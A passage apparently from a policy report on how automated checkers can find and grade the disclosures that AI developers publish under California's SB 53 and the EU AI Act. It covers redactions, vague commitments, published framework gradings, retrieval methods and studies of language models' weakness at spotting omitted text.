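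Small differences in wording also affect the grade. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their safety frameworks, ranks commitments from "must" down to "may". It puts the plain present tense, as in "we test every model", in the top rank because companies use it in policy documents for standing commitments. It also separates lists that follow "including", which fix what a commitment covers, from lists that follow "for example", which only illustrate it, so a company that promises to consult "outside experts, for example universities" doesn't have to consult a university.

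A high grade for detail does not indicate good practice. For example, "We do not use third parties to assess catastrophic risk" is a specific answer. It is clear, and a single contract with an outside tester would prove it wrong. An official may find the answer alarming, but it would be a mistake to ask the company for more detail.

The main reason to keep grades separate is that they call for different follow-up. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) uses a similar scale for countries' AI policies. It gives a 1 when a search supports the conclusion that a provision is absent, and a 2 when a government acknowledges an issue without explaining how its response will work. An absent provision may need a new commitment, while a vague one may need implementing detail. A separate "not scorable" entry covers cases where the evidence supports neither conclusion, and where the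 remedy may be better publication or a reliable translation. The same reasoning applies to company filings, where an official given only an "incomplete" verdict would still have to work out which follow-up was needed.

### Redactions

SB 53 lets developers redact text for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or complying with another law, provided they explain the redaction. A checker that reports the redacted item as missing flags an omission that the law permits.

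A checker can test whether a redaction notice describes the kind of material removed, whether it gives a reason, and whether that reason matches one of the permitted grounds. "Removed for business reasons" matches none of those grounds. A very short notice may still be lawful, because the developer has to explain the redaction only as far as the concern behind it allows. No reader of the public version can tell whether the redaction was necessary, but an investigator who obtained the full text, which the developer has to keep, could check.

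Developers will withhold parts of many answers. In the invented example, the company discloses that an outside laboratory tests its models and which models it tests, and redacts only the methods. The fairest approach is to grade the visible text as usual and record the redaction beside it. An unexplained redaction needs its own flag, because the developer has shown that the information exists but hasn't given the notice the statute requires.

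Developers can also withhold information by writing vaguely, which is probably lawful under SB 53. Unlike a redaction, a vague sentence leaves no visible mark and creates no duty to explain the omission or keep the original. A scoring scheme that deducted points for redactions but not for vague answers would therefore push developers towards vagueness.

### The dispute over detail in SB 53

Critics and defenders of SB 53 largely agree that it demands little detail. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) observes that the law expects companies to describe what they are doing, rather than prove that it works. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) goes further, arguing that nothing in the law would stop a big company from saying that it does essentially nothing about the risks the law covers because it thinks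 them unimportant. A vague framework is therefore probably not a breach in itself, but it could become one if the vagueness misleads. For example, a company that wrote of its "trusted partners" but had none would risk breaking the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements.

Legislators deliberately kept SB 53's requirements loose after the governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the new bill as much narrower and "very light-touch". The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53 also requires less detail in developers' documents, for example by dropping requirements to disclose testing.

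Defenders think this suits a young technology. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour yet, and that disclosure will produce the information lawmakers need to write better rules later. Developers like the freedom too. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) praises the law for "preserving flexibility" in how companies implement their safety measures.

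On the other side, critics argue that a framework can't be enforced if it is too general to violate. Gallagher's main example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay from the watchdog group the Midas Project, is Anthropic, which keeps its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document and published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. Gallagher calls the compliance framework "vague and discretionary" because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding mitigations to them. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it was designed to be easy to pass. Anthropic says the framework covers its risk tiers, approach to mitigations, protection of model weights and incident response, and has revised it several times since. Whoever is right, a checker should grade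 the document the developer designated for compliance, because detail borrowed from a voluntary policy would make the legally binding text look better than it is.

Two cases show that precise wording makes it easier for outsiders to question whether a company has followed its own framework. In August 2025, according to Gallagher, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply to a model made for coding, but anyone could compare the two numbers and question the release. Google's framework called for new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". That clause contains no number, so outsiders can only argue about what "material" means. In February 2026,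 Google released an updated reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further tests.

The first public allegation under SB 53 also involved a dispute over wording. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project alleged that the company then released the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at that risk level. OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that the model lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".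 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that it didn't look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI faced this accusation because its framework specified safeguards for a named risk level. Had the framework promised only "appropriate safeguards for powerful models", the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare the release against. Precision exposes a company to legal risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a cautious legal department may well prefer vaguer wording.

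The defenders' argument is strong against a law that prescribes methods, but weaker against a requirement that each company describe its own method precisely. California could let developers choose any threshold and still require them to define it clearly enough that a reader can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic values the law for ensuring that companies can't quietly abandon their safety practices, and outsiders can notice such a change only if the original description was clear. However, a precise commitment can turn out to be wrong within months in this field, and the company must then publish a justification for every material correction.

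California has not settled how much detail SB 53 demands. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists "how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be" among the choices the state makes as it starts implementing the law, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. According to the report, the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. Officials can't check a claim that is too general to be false, so their ability to check depends on how much detail the state asks for. The report predicts that these early choices will shape how California manages AI risk for years, and SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

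Until California sets the cut-off between vague and specific answers, a checker should make it a setting that users can see and change. A flag on a Californian framework should say that the answer lacks detail, without suggesting that the developer has broken the law.

### How people have graded real frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they published a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

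Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The team also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best result any of the twelve had achieved on each criterion:

| Dimension | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
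| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The 75% governance score combines the strongest parts of different companies' frameworks. Every individual company scored lower, which suggests that much of the detail missing from one company's framework is already provided by another.

The criterion on having an executive in charge of risk shows how the scores relate to the five grades. Anthropic documented a similar position in detail and scored 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each mentioned a related role without describing it in detail and scored 25%. The median was 0%. These three scores roughly correspond to specific, vague and missing information. Averages hide this distinction, because a company could score 25% on a whole dimension by giving vague answers throughout, or by giving a few excellent answers and no answers on everything else.

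Much of the team's criticism concerned discretionary or subjective language. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. Companies often defined thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no measurable condition. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

These scores measure frameworks against good practice in high-risk industries, not compliance with SB 53, so a framework could cover all ten Californian subjects lawfully and still score 18%. Stelling and colleagues also list as limitations that scoring involves subjective judgement and that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. For someone building a checker, the published quotations and reasoning are more useful than the percentages, because an expert could review them again and assign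 the five grades.

A more recent grading, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers frameworks that companies published or updated after the Californian law took effect. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The index found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-making authority.

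The experts saw a summary of relevant SB 53 provisions as background, and the Future of Life Institute states that it was not a rubric. Each expert weighed the indicators as they saw fit and gave one grade for the whole domain. The grades are therefore of little use for testing verdicts on single items, and they don't distinguish missing documentation from weak documentation. For example, Z.ai had published no framework, and its D-, which largely reflected Chinese regulation, was one step below the grade of xAI, which had published one. No published grading appears to use SB 53's own ten subjects as its criteria.

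Any grade also applies only to the version of the framework that people read. Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The later version refers to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which lowers the clause from specific to vague on the five-grade scale, although the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI replaced its early commitment to continue enabling "external research and government access" with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

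The quotations are easy to check against the documents. The percentages are less certain because language models did the first round of coding and the repeat checks, and the only human coder, Zhu, settled the disagreements. The examples still show a weakness in SB 53's rule on changes, which lets a developer justify a material modification in general terms without listing which commitments changed. A checker that grades the old and new versions item by item could show which answers have become vaguer.

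### How people have graded training-data summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues built a far more detailed instrument for assessing the EU's public training-data summaries. They derived its 242 metrics from the Commission's template and from research on the quality of documentation and data, and grouped them under six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness measure how transparent a summary is, while accessibility and comprehension measure how useful it is to the people who need it.

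The instrument scores completeness separately from clarity to distinguish empty fields from unclear answers. The team designed it for both good-faith providers, who fill in every field and clearly make an effort, and bad-faith providers, who leave fields empty or fill them with ambiguous or unhelpful text. The team regards a low-quality summary as potentially in breach of Article 53(1)(d). That conclusion is possible because the article requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary; the word "approaches" does not support it.

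An exhaustive search found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026. The team applied the metrics to them and found that providers had completed some parts of the template sufficiently but had trouble with others. Many major providers had released new models by then without publishing any summaries for them, so the five summaries are not evidence of how the largest companies fill in the template. The Commission also could not enforce the duty until more than six months after that date.

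The 242 metrics are spread unevenly across the template, with 54 for general information about the provider and model, 46 for data scraped from websites, and 14 for data from users. The team scores each section separately because a total score would reveal little to someone worried about a company training on private conversations. Some metrics, such as whether the document is easy to navigate, go beyond what the Act requires of the text. A checker that adopted all the metrics would need to mark which ones have a basis in the law, or it would report a poor layout in the same way as an undisclosed data source.

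## Finding the passage that answers each item

A checker has to find the answer to each item before grading it. Someone first collects the documents. The checker then loads them whole or splits them into fragments, searches them with one question per item, returns the relevant passages with their locations, and links each passage to every item it helps to answer. An error at any of these steps carries through to the grade, because the language model grades only the text it is given.

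### Collecting the documents

An official at the AI Office who has requested a Model Documentation Form receives most of the answers in one file. Anyone checking compliance with SB 53 has to gather documents from company websites, where the information is often spread out. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists system cards for each new model family, risk reports every three to six months, a voluntary safety policy, a separate compliance framework and a usage policy. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). It applies parts of the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still treats as the foundation of its approach. A checker that loads only the new framework may miss definitions that the framework relies on.

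The person collecting the documents should record each document's legal role so that the checker doesn't count a passage in a voluntary policy as answering an SB 53 item.

A checker that relies on a saved link could grade a framework that no longer applies. xAI (2025) dated its first framework for the Californian law 30 December 2025 and described two major categories of risk in it. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) describes four and is at a different web address. File format can also be an obstacle. When Anthropic first published its compliance framework, the web viewer made it hard to download the document or copy text from it.

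An AI agent, a language model that can run searches and open pages on its own, could do some of this collecting. The best evidence on how well this works comes from the latest edition of an annual index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, the team searched public sources by hand, and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched independently under the same restrictions. Annotators from the team then compared the two sets of findings.

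On average, the agent found information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found on 8. It found extra information on more indicators than people did for five of the six companies, and tied with them for Alibaba at 16 each. The manual search had taken weeks of work.

The agent performed better on "downstream" indicators, such as usage policies and distribution, than on "upstream" indicators, such as training data, computation and energy. It added information on 3 to 14 downstream indicators per company, but on at most one upstream indicator, and it missed information on up to eight upstream indicators. Wan and colleagues think this is because upstream information usually requires reading a few documents in depth, while downstream information is easy to find across many pages.

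This difference matters for the EU law because Annex XI covers mostly upstream subjects. The evidence is thin, however. Some of the six companies disclosed almost nothing about upstream subjects, so there was little to find, and newer models have since overtaken Claude 4.

People's errors were mostly omissions, but the agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant. The team reviewed everything the agent retrieved, often needing expert knowledge to tell whether it fitted the indicator, and people assigned all the scores. The results support using an agent to widen a human search, but they don't show that an agent could replace one.

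### Reading in fragments or reading the whole document

The designer can have the language model read the documents in full or use a program to search them in fragments. In a typical fragment search, the program cuts the text into pieces of a few hundred words, converts each piece and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and passes the pieces closest to the question to the model. This takes little computation and scales to thousands of pages, but the model never receives the pieces that the search leaves out, or the text around the pieces it selects.

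xAI's current framework shows how this can go wrong. One of the items in SB 53 is what triggers an update to the framework. xAI writes that it may run smaller evaluations of a model at "appropriate trigger points", and lists four, among them the release of an updated model and a serious incident. If a fragment begins at the list, the passage looks like an ideal answer. But the preceding sentence makes clear that these events trigger new tests of a model. The sentence that does concern updates is in the introduction, where xAI writes that it "will review this Framework periodically". It doesn't contain the word "trigger", so a search might rank it lower than the wrong passage.

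A model that reads the whole framework can compare both passages. The framework is a few thousand words long, so it fits easily into the context window of any current frontier model. Loading a document of this length in full for every item makes sense, because twenty readings still add up to less text than one long system card.

A system card can run to hundreds of pages, and a language model can overlook a sentence in the middle of a very long text even when the whole text fits in its context window. Rereading the full text for each of thirty items also costs more, although many AI companies charge less when a customer sends the same text repeatedly. For long documents, a checker could read each chapter in full, also run a fragment search across the whole collection, and keep every passage that either method finds. Each fragment should include its section heading and a few sentences of the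 surrounding text.

No published study seems to have compared the two methods on Annex XI or SB 53 documents. The Transparency Index results suggest that full reading works better for training data and computation, but this evidence is indirect because the Index compared an agent with people. Running both methods on the same twenty frameworks and counting the passages each one missed could settle the question with fairly little work.

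### Asking for a quotation and a location

Each prompt should cover only one item. If a prompt covers ten, the model may answer the easy ones well and the rest superficially, and it's difficult to tell which quotation supports which answer. The prompt should include the legal wording, a plain explanation of the item, and any near misses the designer knows about. For the item on updating the framework, for example, the prompt could explain that events that trigger a new test of a model don't count.

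The model should return the exact words of each relevant passage, so that ordinary code can check that they appear in the document. This catches invented quotations, but whether a passage answers the item has to be judged separately.

A program that checks quotations by exact comparison should first remove running titles and line breaks from the extracted text. Otherwise, a correct quotation can fail. In xAI's file, for example, the sentence about protecting model weights runs across a page break, so the extracted text has the document's running title between "Mitigations include" and the list of mitigations. Splitting the file by page would also separate the list from the words that introduce it.

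The location given for a passage has to be precise enough for a person to find it in seconds. Section numbers alone are not always enough, because xAI's framework has two sections numbered 2.3, one on deciding whether a risk is acceptable and one on safety mitigations. Giving the page number, heading and quotation together is safer.

People have done this kind of mapping by hand. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sorts quotations from twelve companies' policies under nine subjects, such as capability thresholds and the security of model weights, and places the matching clauses of the EU Code and SB 53 beside them. It gives page numbers for most of the quotations. A designer could test a search tool by checking whether it finds the same passages. But the mapping would need revision before it could serve as an answer key, because METR's nine subjects differ from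 SB 53's ten and companies have since replaced some of the policies.

### Different names for the same thing

Developers use different words for the same information, and the law often uses another. SB 53 refers to "thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. In the policies that METR collected, Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels", Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds", and OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" thresholds. Microsoft rates capabilities as low, medium, high or critical risk, while Meta ties its thresholds to catastrophic "outcomes" that a model might enable. A search for "threshold" would find some of these passages and miss others.

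Section names vary more among smaller developers. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) analysed documentation for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38, and even licence information under eight. They grouped the names with fuzzy matching, which looks for similar spellings, so the counts depend on how similar two names had to be to be grouped together.

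A language model handles differences in wording better than a keyword search because it can recognise that "Critical Capability Levels" are a kind of threshold. It can also recognise misspellings. For example, a keyword search for "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) would miss the line describing xAI's filters for such requests, because xAI writes "CRBN risks" there.

Keywords also produce false matches. When Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched Hugging Face for mentions of the AI Act, the search term "AIA" accounted for about 1,400 false positives among the roughly 3,300 records they labelled. Many came from projects on Arosi, a language whose international code is "aia", and others from garbled text containing the same letters. Two people had to read the records to remove the false matches.

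Sometimes a passage is hard to find because the item's meaning is unclear. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared ethics guidelines with ten model cards by hand, and needed three rounds of analysis to produce a list of 43 documentation requirements. In the second round, they split their categories into smaller parts because this made the themes clearer. One person did most of the work in each round, and a second reviewed the categories. Matching prose to requirements takes judgement even when people do it, so a checker should be able to return two or three candidate passages instead of only one.

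A common format would remove much of the problem. Mamirov and colleagues recommend that developers publish their documentation in a machine-readable form with fixed fields, as well as in a PDF or on a web page. The EU's Form already provides fixed fields, but a checker for Californian frameworks will have to handle whatever headings companies choose.

### The AI Transparency Atlas

Mamirov and colleagues also built a complete checker that searches for evidence and grades it. Their December 2025 paper is the closest published precedent for the procedure described here. They scored 50 models against a list of their own, based on Annex IV of the AI Act, an earlier edition of the Transparency Index and the categories they had found in existing documents. The list has eight weighted sections:

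| Section | Weight | Rows | Heaviest rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% | 9 | Disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations, deception (4% each) |
| Critical risk | 20% | 5 | CBRN, cyber risk (5% each) |
| Model details | 15% | 9 | Architecture (4%) |
| Model data | 15% | 3 | Training dataset (7%) |
| Intended use | 10% | 3 | Primary intended uses (5%) |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% | 3 | All equal (2% each) |
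| Implementation and sustainability | 5% | 3 | Hardware, software (2% each) |
| Risk mitigations | 4% | 1 | Risk mitigation (4%) |

For each entry on the list, the program writes search queries and sends them to Perplexity's search service, which returns chunks of text, with their sources, from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and other public pages. Three language models then read the chunks independently. Each labels the information "detailed" if it is specific and actionable, "mentioned" if it is superficial or vague, or "absent" if the model finds nothing relevant. The program takes the majority label for each entry and combines the results using the weights. The labels correspond roughly to specific, vague and missing on the five-grade scale. Boilerplate falls under "mentioned", and there is no label for withheld information.

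The whole exercise cost less than $3, or under six cents for each of the 50 models documented. At that price, a regulator could recheck every public document each week. The three models that did the checking probably read short extracts, because $3 would hardly pay for them to read 50 sets of long documents in full for every question.

Mamirov and colleagues report scores of about 80% for xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and below 60% for most providers. The 50 models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour (148 of a possible 200, or 74%), followed by hallucinations (124, or 62%) and child safety (116, or 58%). Each of these rows is worth 4 points per model.

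These scores are a poor measure of compliance with either law, partly because Annex IV is the list for high-risk systems. The Atlas gives energy use 1% of the total and has no separate row for the amount of training computation, the licence or the acceptable use policy, all of which are listed in Annex XI. It gives 2% to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, which isn't listed there. The Atlas also has no rows for most of SB 53's ten subjects, such as internal governance or incident response.

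The paper's description of the method also has gaps. The text mentions 23 subsections, but the table of weights has 36 rows, so it is unclear how many questions the program used for each model. Mamirov and colleagues also don't say how they handle cases where the three models assign three different labels, or how many points a "mentioned" label is worth.

More importantly, they do not compare the program's verdicts with human ones. They describe running it on many kinds of model as validation, but this shows only that it can process varied documents, not how often it is right. The vote among three models can correct an occasional misreading by one of them, but it can't replace a comparison with human verdicts because all three read the same search results. If the search misses the relevant page, or returns a page about an older version of the model, they are likely to agree on the wrong label.

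xAI's score in the Transparency Index is one reason to make that comparison. Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score in the Index, in the same month that the Atlas gave it about 80%. Both scores could be fair. The Index assessed Grok 3, while the Atlas team reviewed documentation for the later Grok 4.1. The two lists also weight topics differently. The Index has 34 upstream indicators, on which xAI scored at most 3 points, while the Atlas puts 45% of its weight on safety evaluation and critical risk. But part of the gap could also exist because the search returned loosely related pages and the models accepted them. A person could check this by reading the passages behind xAI's "detailed" labels.

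The Atlas shows that someone can build the full sequence of search, grading and scoring with ordinary tools and almost no money. An SB 53 or Annex XI checker would need a different list of items, and it would have to search the filing itself instead of the open web, because a general web search can find an answer in a blog post that the developer never included in the document the law requires.

### Mapping xAI's framework to SB 53

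xAI's framework of June 2026 is short enough to work through by hand. The table below matches its passages to three of SB 53's subjects (standards, the security of model weights, and incidents), each divided into items as a checker would need. The last row shows a passage that a search could easily return for a fourth subject, third-party assessment, but which doesn't answer the item.

| Item | Passage | Section | Match? |
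|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporating national standards | "NIST's AI Risk Management Framework" | 1 | Yes |
| Incorporating international standards | "ISO/IEC 42001" | 1 | Yes |
| Securing weights against outsiders | "encryption of model weights, role-based access controls, and real-time monitoring", with a list of threats that includes "state-sponsored actors" | 2.4 | Yes |
| Securing weights against insiders | The same controls, with "insider threats" from the same list | 2.4 | Yes |
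| Identifying incidents | "Real-time monitoring, telemetry, and alerting of threshold breaches via internal tooling" | 3 | Yes |
| Responding to incidents | "we may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | 3 | Yes |
| Using third parties to assess catastrophic risk | "supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations" | 2.4 | No |

A "yes" means only that the passage addresses the item. Whether it gives enough detail is a matter for the grade.

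One sentence in the introduction answers the first two items, because NIST is a US government agency and ISO and IEC are international bodies. It doesn't settle the third, industry best practice, so the checker has to keep looking. It might find further evidence for the item on national standards in Section 2.4, whose heading is about security. There, xAI bases its information security on NIST 800-171, a US standard for protecting sensitive information.

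The items on weights need two passages each. xAI lists the attackers it considers in one paragraph and the protective measures in the next. A fragment containing only the second paragraph would show how the company protects the weights but not whether it has considered its own staff as possible attackers. SB 53's clause also covers unauthorised modification, while xAI's sentence refers to preventing "unauthorized transfer". Access controls probably help against both, but the checker should point out the difference to a reviewer.

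The next paragraph of the same section mentions encryption, access restrictions and role-based authorisation, so it shares most of its vocabulary with the passage on weights. But its stated aim is to protect "personal data and user content". If the search returned only this paragraph, a careless checker would mistake xAI's privacy measures for an answer about weights.

Section 3 of the framework covers both incident items together. xAI lists the channels through which it may learn of an incident, including internal testing, employees and public comments on X, and then the steps it may take, such as revoking accounts or shutting down a system. It also promises to send authorities a copy of the incident report when the law requires one. That promise is relevant to the EU duty to report serious incidents, so the checker should also attach it to the EU list.

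The row on third parties contains the most instructive mistake. In a SOC 2 Type II evaluation, an outside auditor examines whether a company's information security controls worked over a period of time. The passage therefore mentions a third party, an assessment and a company's safeguards, which is almost everything a search tool would look for. But the auditor doesn't assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

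xAI would have a better argument on the other half of the same clause, third-party assessment of mitigations. Protecting the weights from theft is itself a mitigation of catastrophic risk, and an outside audit of security might cover it. The passage doesn't state whether the audit included the systems that hold the weights. A good checker would reject the passage for the item on assessing risk, list it as a possible match for the item on mitigations, and give its reason in both cases. It would then continue through the rest of the framework for a better answer to each.

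## Detecting a missing disclosure

When the search finds no passage that answers an item, the checker has to decide whether to call the item missing. This is harder to support than a verdict that an answer is vague, where the checker can quote the answer and explain what it lacks, because there is nothing to quote. Language models are also much worse at noticing absent text than at judging text that is present, and the way a checker asks its questions can reduce or worsen this weakness.

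### How well models notice missing text

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, June 2025) was the first clear measurement of how well language models detect missing text. It gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. An ordinary file-comparison program would make no mistakes on this task. The documents were poems, number sequences, and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). The original and the copy together averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so every model could easily read both at once.

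The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of the lines a model listed that were missing, and recall is the share of the missing lines that it listed. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If ten lines are missing and a model lists eight, six of them correctly, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is about 67%. A model that listed the whole poem would have perfect recall but very low precision, and so a low F1.

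Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, averaged 69.6%, and the best score was 71.2%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both did well on numbers but badly on pull requests, where no model scored above 40%. Reasoning at length before answering raised Claude's average only from 66.9% to 69.6%, although the reasoning was typically longer than the documents. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may struggle to check a filing that omits one item out of thirty.

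The same models were good at detecting added text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had scored 73.5% on poems and 35.7% on pull requests when lines were missing.

Fu and colleagues think the cause is attention, the mechanism by which current language models use their input. As a model generates each word, it scores every piece of the input for relevance and relies most on the pieces with the highest scores. A deleted line gets no score because it isn't in the input, whereas an inserted line can get a high one. To test this, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed one. Claude's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and its score on pull requests rose from 35.7% to 64.9%. The result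 fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed the model how many lines were missing and where, which would help whatever the cause.

The EU's Model Documentation Form has labelled fields. If a provider leaves one empty, the label stays on the page, and a few lines of code can find the gap. A framework published under California's SB 53 is continuous prose under headings the developer chose, so if the developer skips a subject, nothing in the text marks the omission.

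Newer models have solved part of the original test. The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still shows only the 14 models from 2025. But in *Croissant Tasks*, a paper on making AI tests easier to reproduce, Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write new versions of the benchmark and run them on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences. On pull requests it scored 23.4% in one version and 44.7% in the other, so that result depends heavily on the setup. Claude 4 Sonnet is several generations old, and today's best models may well do better.

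AbsenceBench most resembles comparing two versions of a safety framework to find deleted commitments, a task suited to ordinary code. Most filings have no complete original to compare against. Fu and colleagues expect models to do worse without one, and also when the missing content is an idea that could be worded in many ways.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied the harder kind of omission using AI scribes, which draft a doctor's note from the audio of a medical consultation. Companies often use a second language model, known as a judge, to compare the note with the transcript and flag problems. They tested whether the judge detects when the note leaves something out, such as an allergy the patient mentioned.

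The team built 500 pairs of notes from acted, simulated and invented consultations. Each pair contained a complete note and a copy with exactly one known error. In 298 pairs the copy was missing a fact, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered one. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed the team's checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

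The team then built eight simple judges by varying three choices: whether to ask only about accuracy or also about completeness, whether to request a yes/no verdict or a score out of ten, and whether to ask once or combine eight answers. The team first measured how often each judge scored the flawed note below the complete version, counting ties as half. Random guessing would get 0.50. The judges' results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

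In practice, a judge receives a single note and must either flag it or pass it. On this task, the best of the scored designs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yes/no judges that were also asked about completeness flagged over 40% of notes with an omission, but also nearly a third of complete notes.

Fox and colleagues tried several obvious remedies. Their company's production judge had an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting it lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised detection to 25.6%, but in all three versions the judge also flagged 12.1% of complete notes. Combining eight answers raised the best design's paired score only from 0.585 to 0.634. A program that repeatedly rewrote the prompt and kept the best-scoring versions produced no improvement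 that held up on new notes.

Letting a plain judge reason at length raised its paired score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670, but its score on added and altered facts rose too, so the gap remained. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better from the start. With a plain prompt about accuracy and completeness, it flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and only 2.1% of complete notes. But its paired scores were still 0.96 for added or altered facts and 0.68 for omissions. Stronger models will probably catch more omissions and are worth testing for designers, but changing the model did not remove the imbalance.

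People don't seem to find omissions harder to catch than errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions, and about the same share of planted errors.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

Fox and colleagues got better results when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The general question "Does the note leave anything out?" doesn't specify what to look for. Listing the facts first replaces it with ordinary searches that have yes-or-no answers, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?"

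The team tested two ways to find critical facts missing from a note. The first was a pipeline in which a model extracted about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. The pipeline then removed weak or duplicate facts, graded the rest by medical importance, and checked each one against the note. It looked again for any fact it had judged absent, and flagged the note if a critical fact was still missing. The second was a single prompt that told the model to list the facts and check them in one go. The prompt-rewriting program had produced this prompt earlier, but the prompt worked only once the team gave the model enough room to carry out the instructions.

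| Method | Test notes with an omission flagged | Complete test notes flagged | Real notes with an omission flagged | Real notes with no known error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scored judge, asked an open question | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline that lists and checks facts | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

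The single prompt detects more and cost about 5 cents a note, against 45 cents for the pipeline, but it returns only a score. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, so a person can check the flag in seconds. A physician compared ten notes on which the pipeline and the best open-question judge disagreed. Without knowing which method had produced which verdict, the physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten. The physician is one of the paper's authors, and the authors sell evaluation tools, but they have released their prompts and test results.

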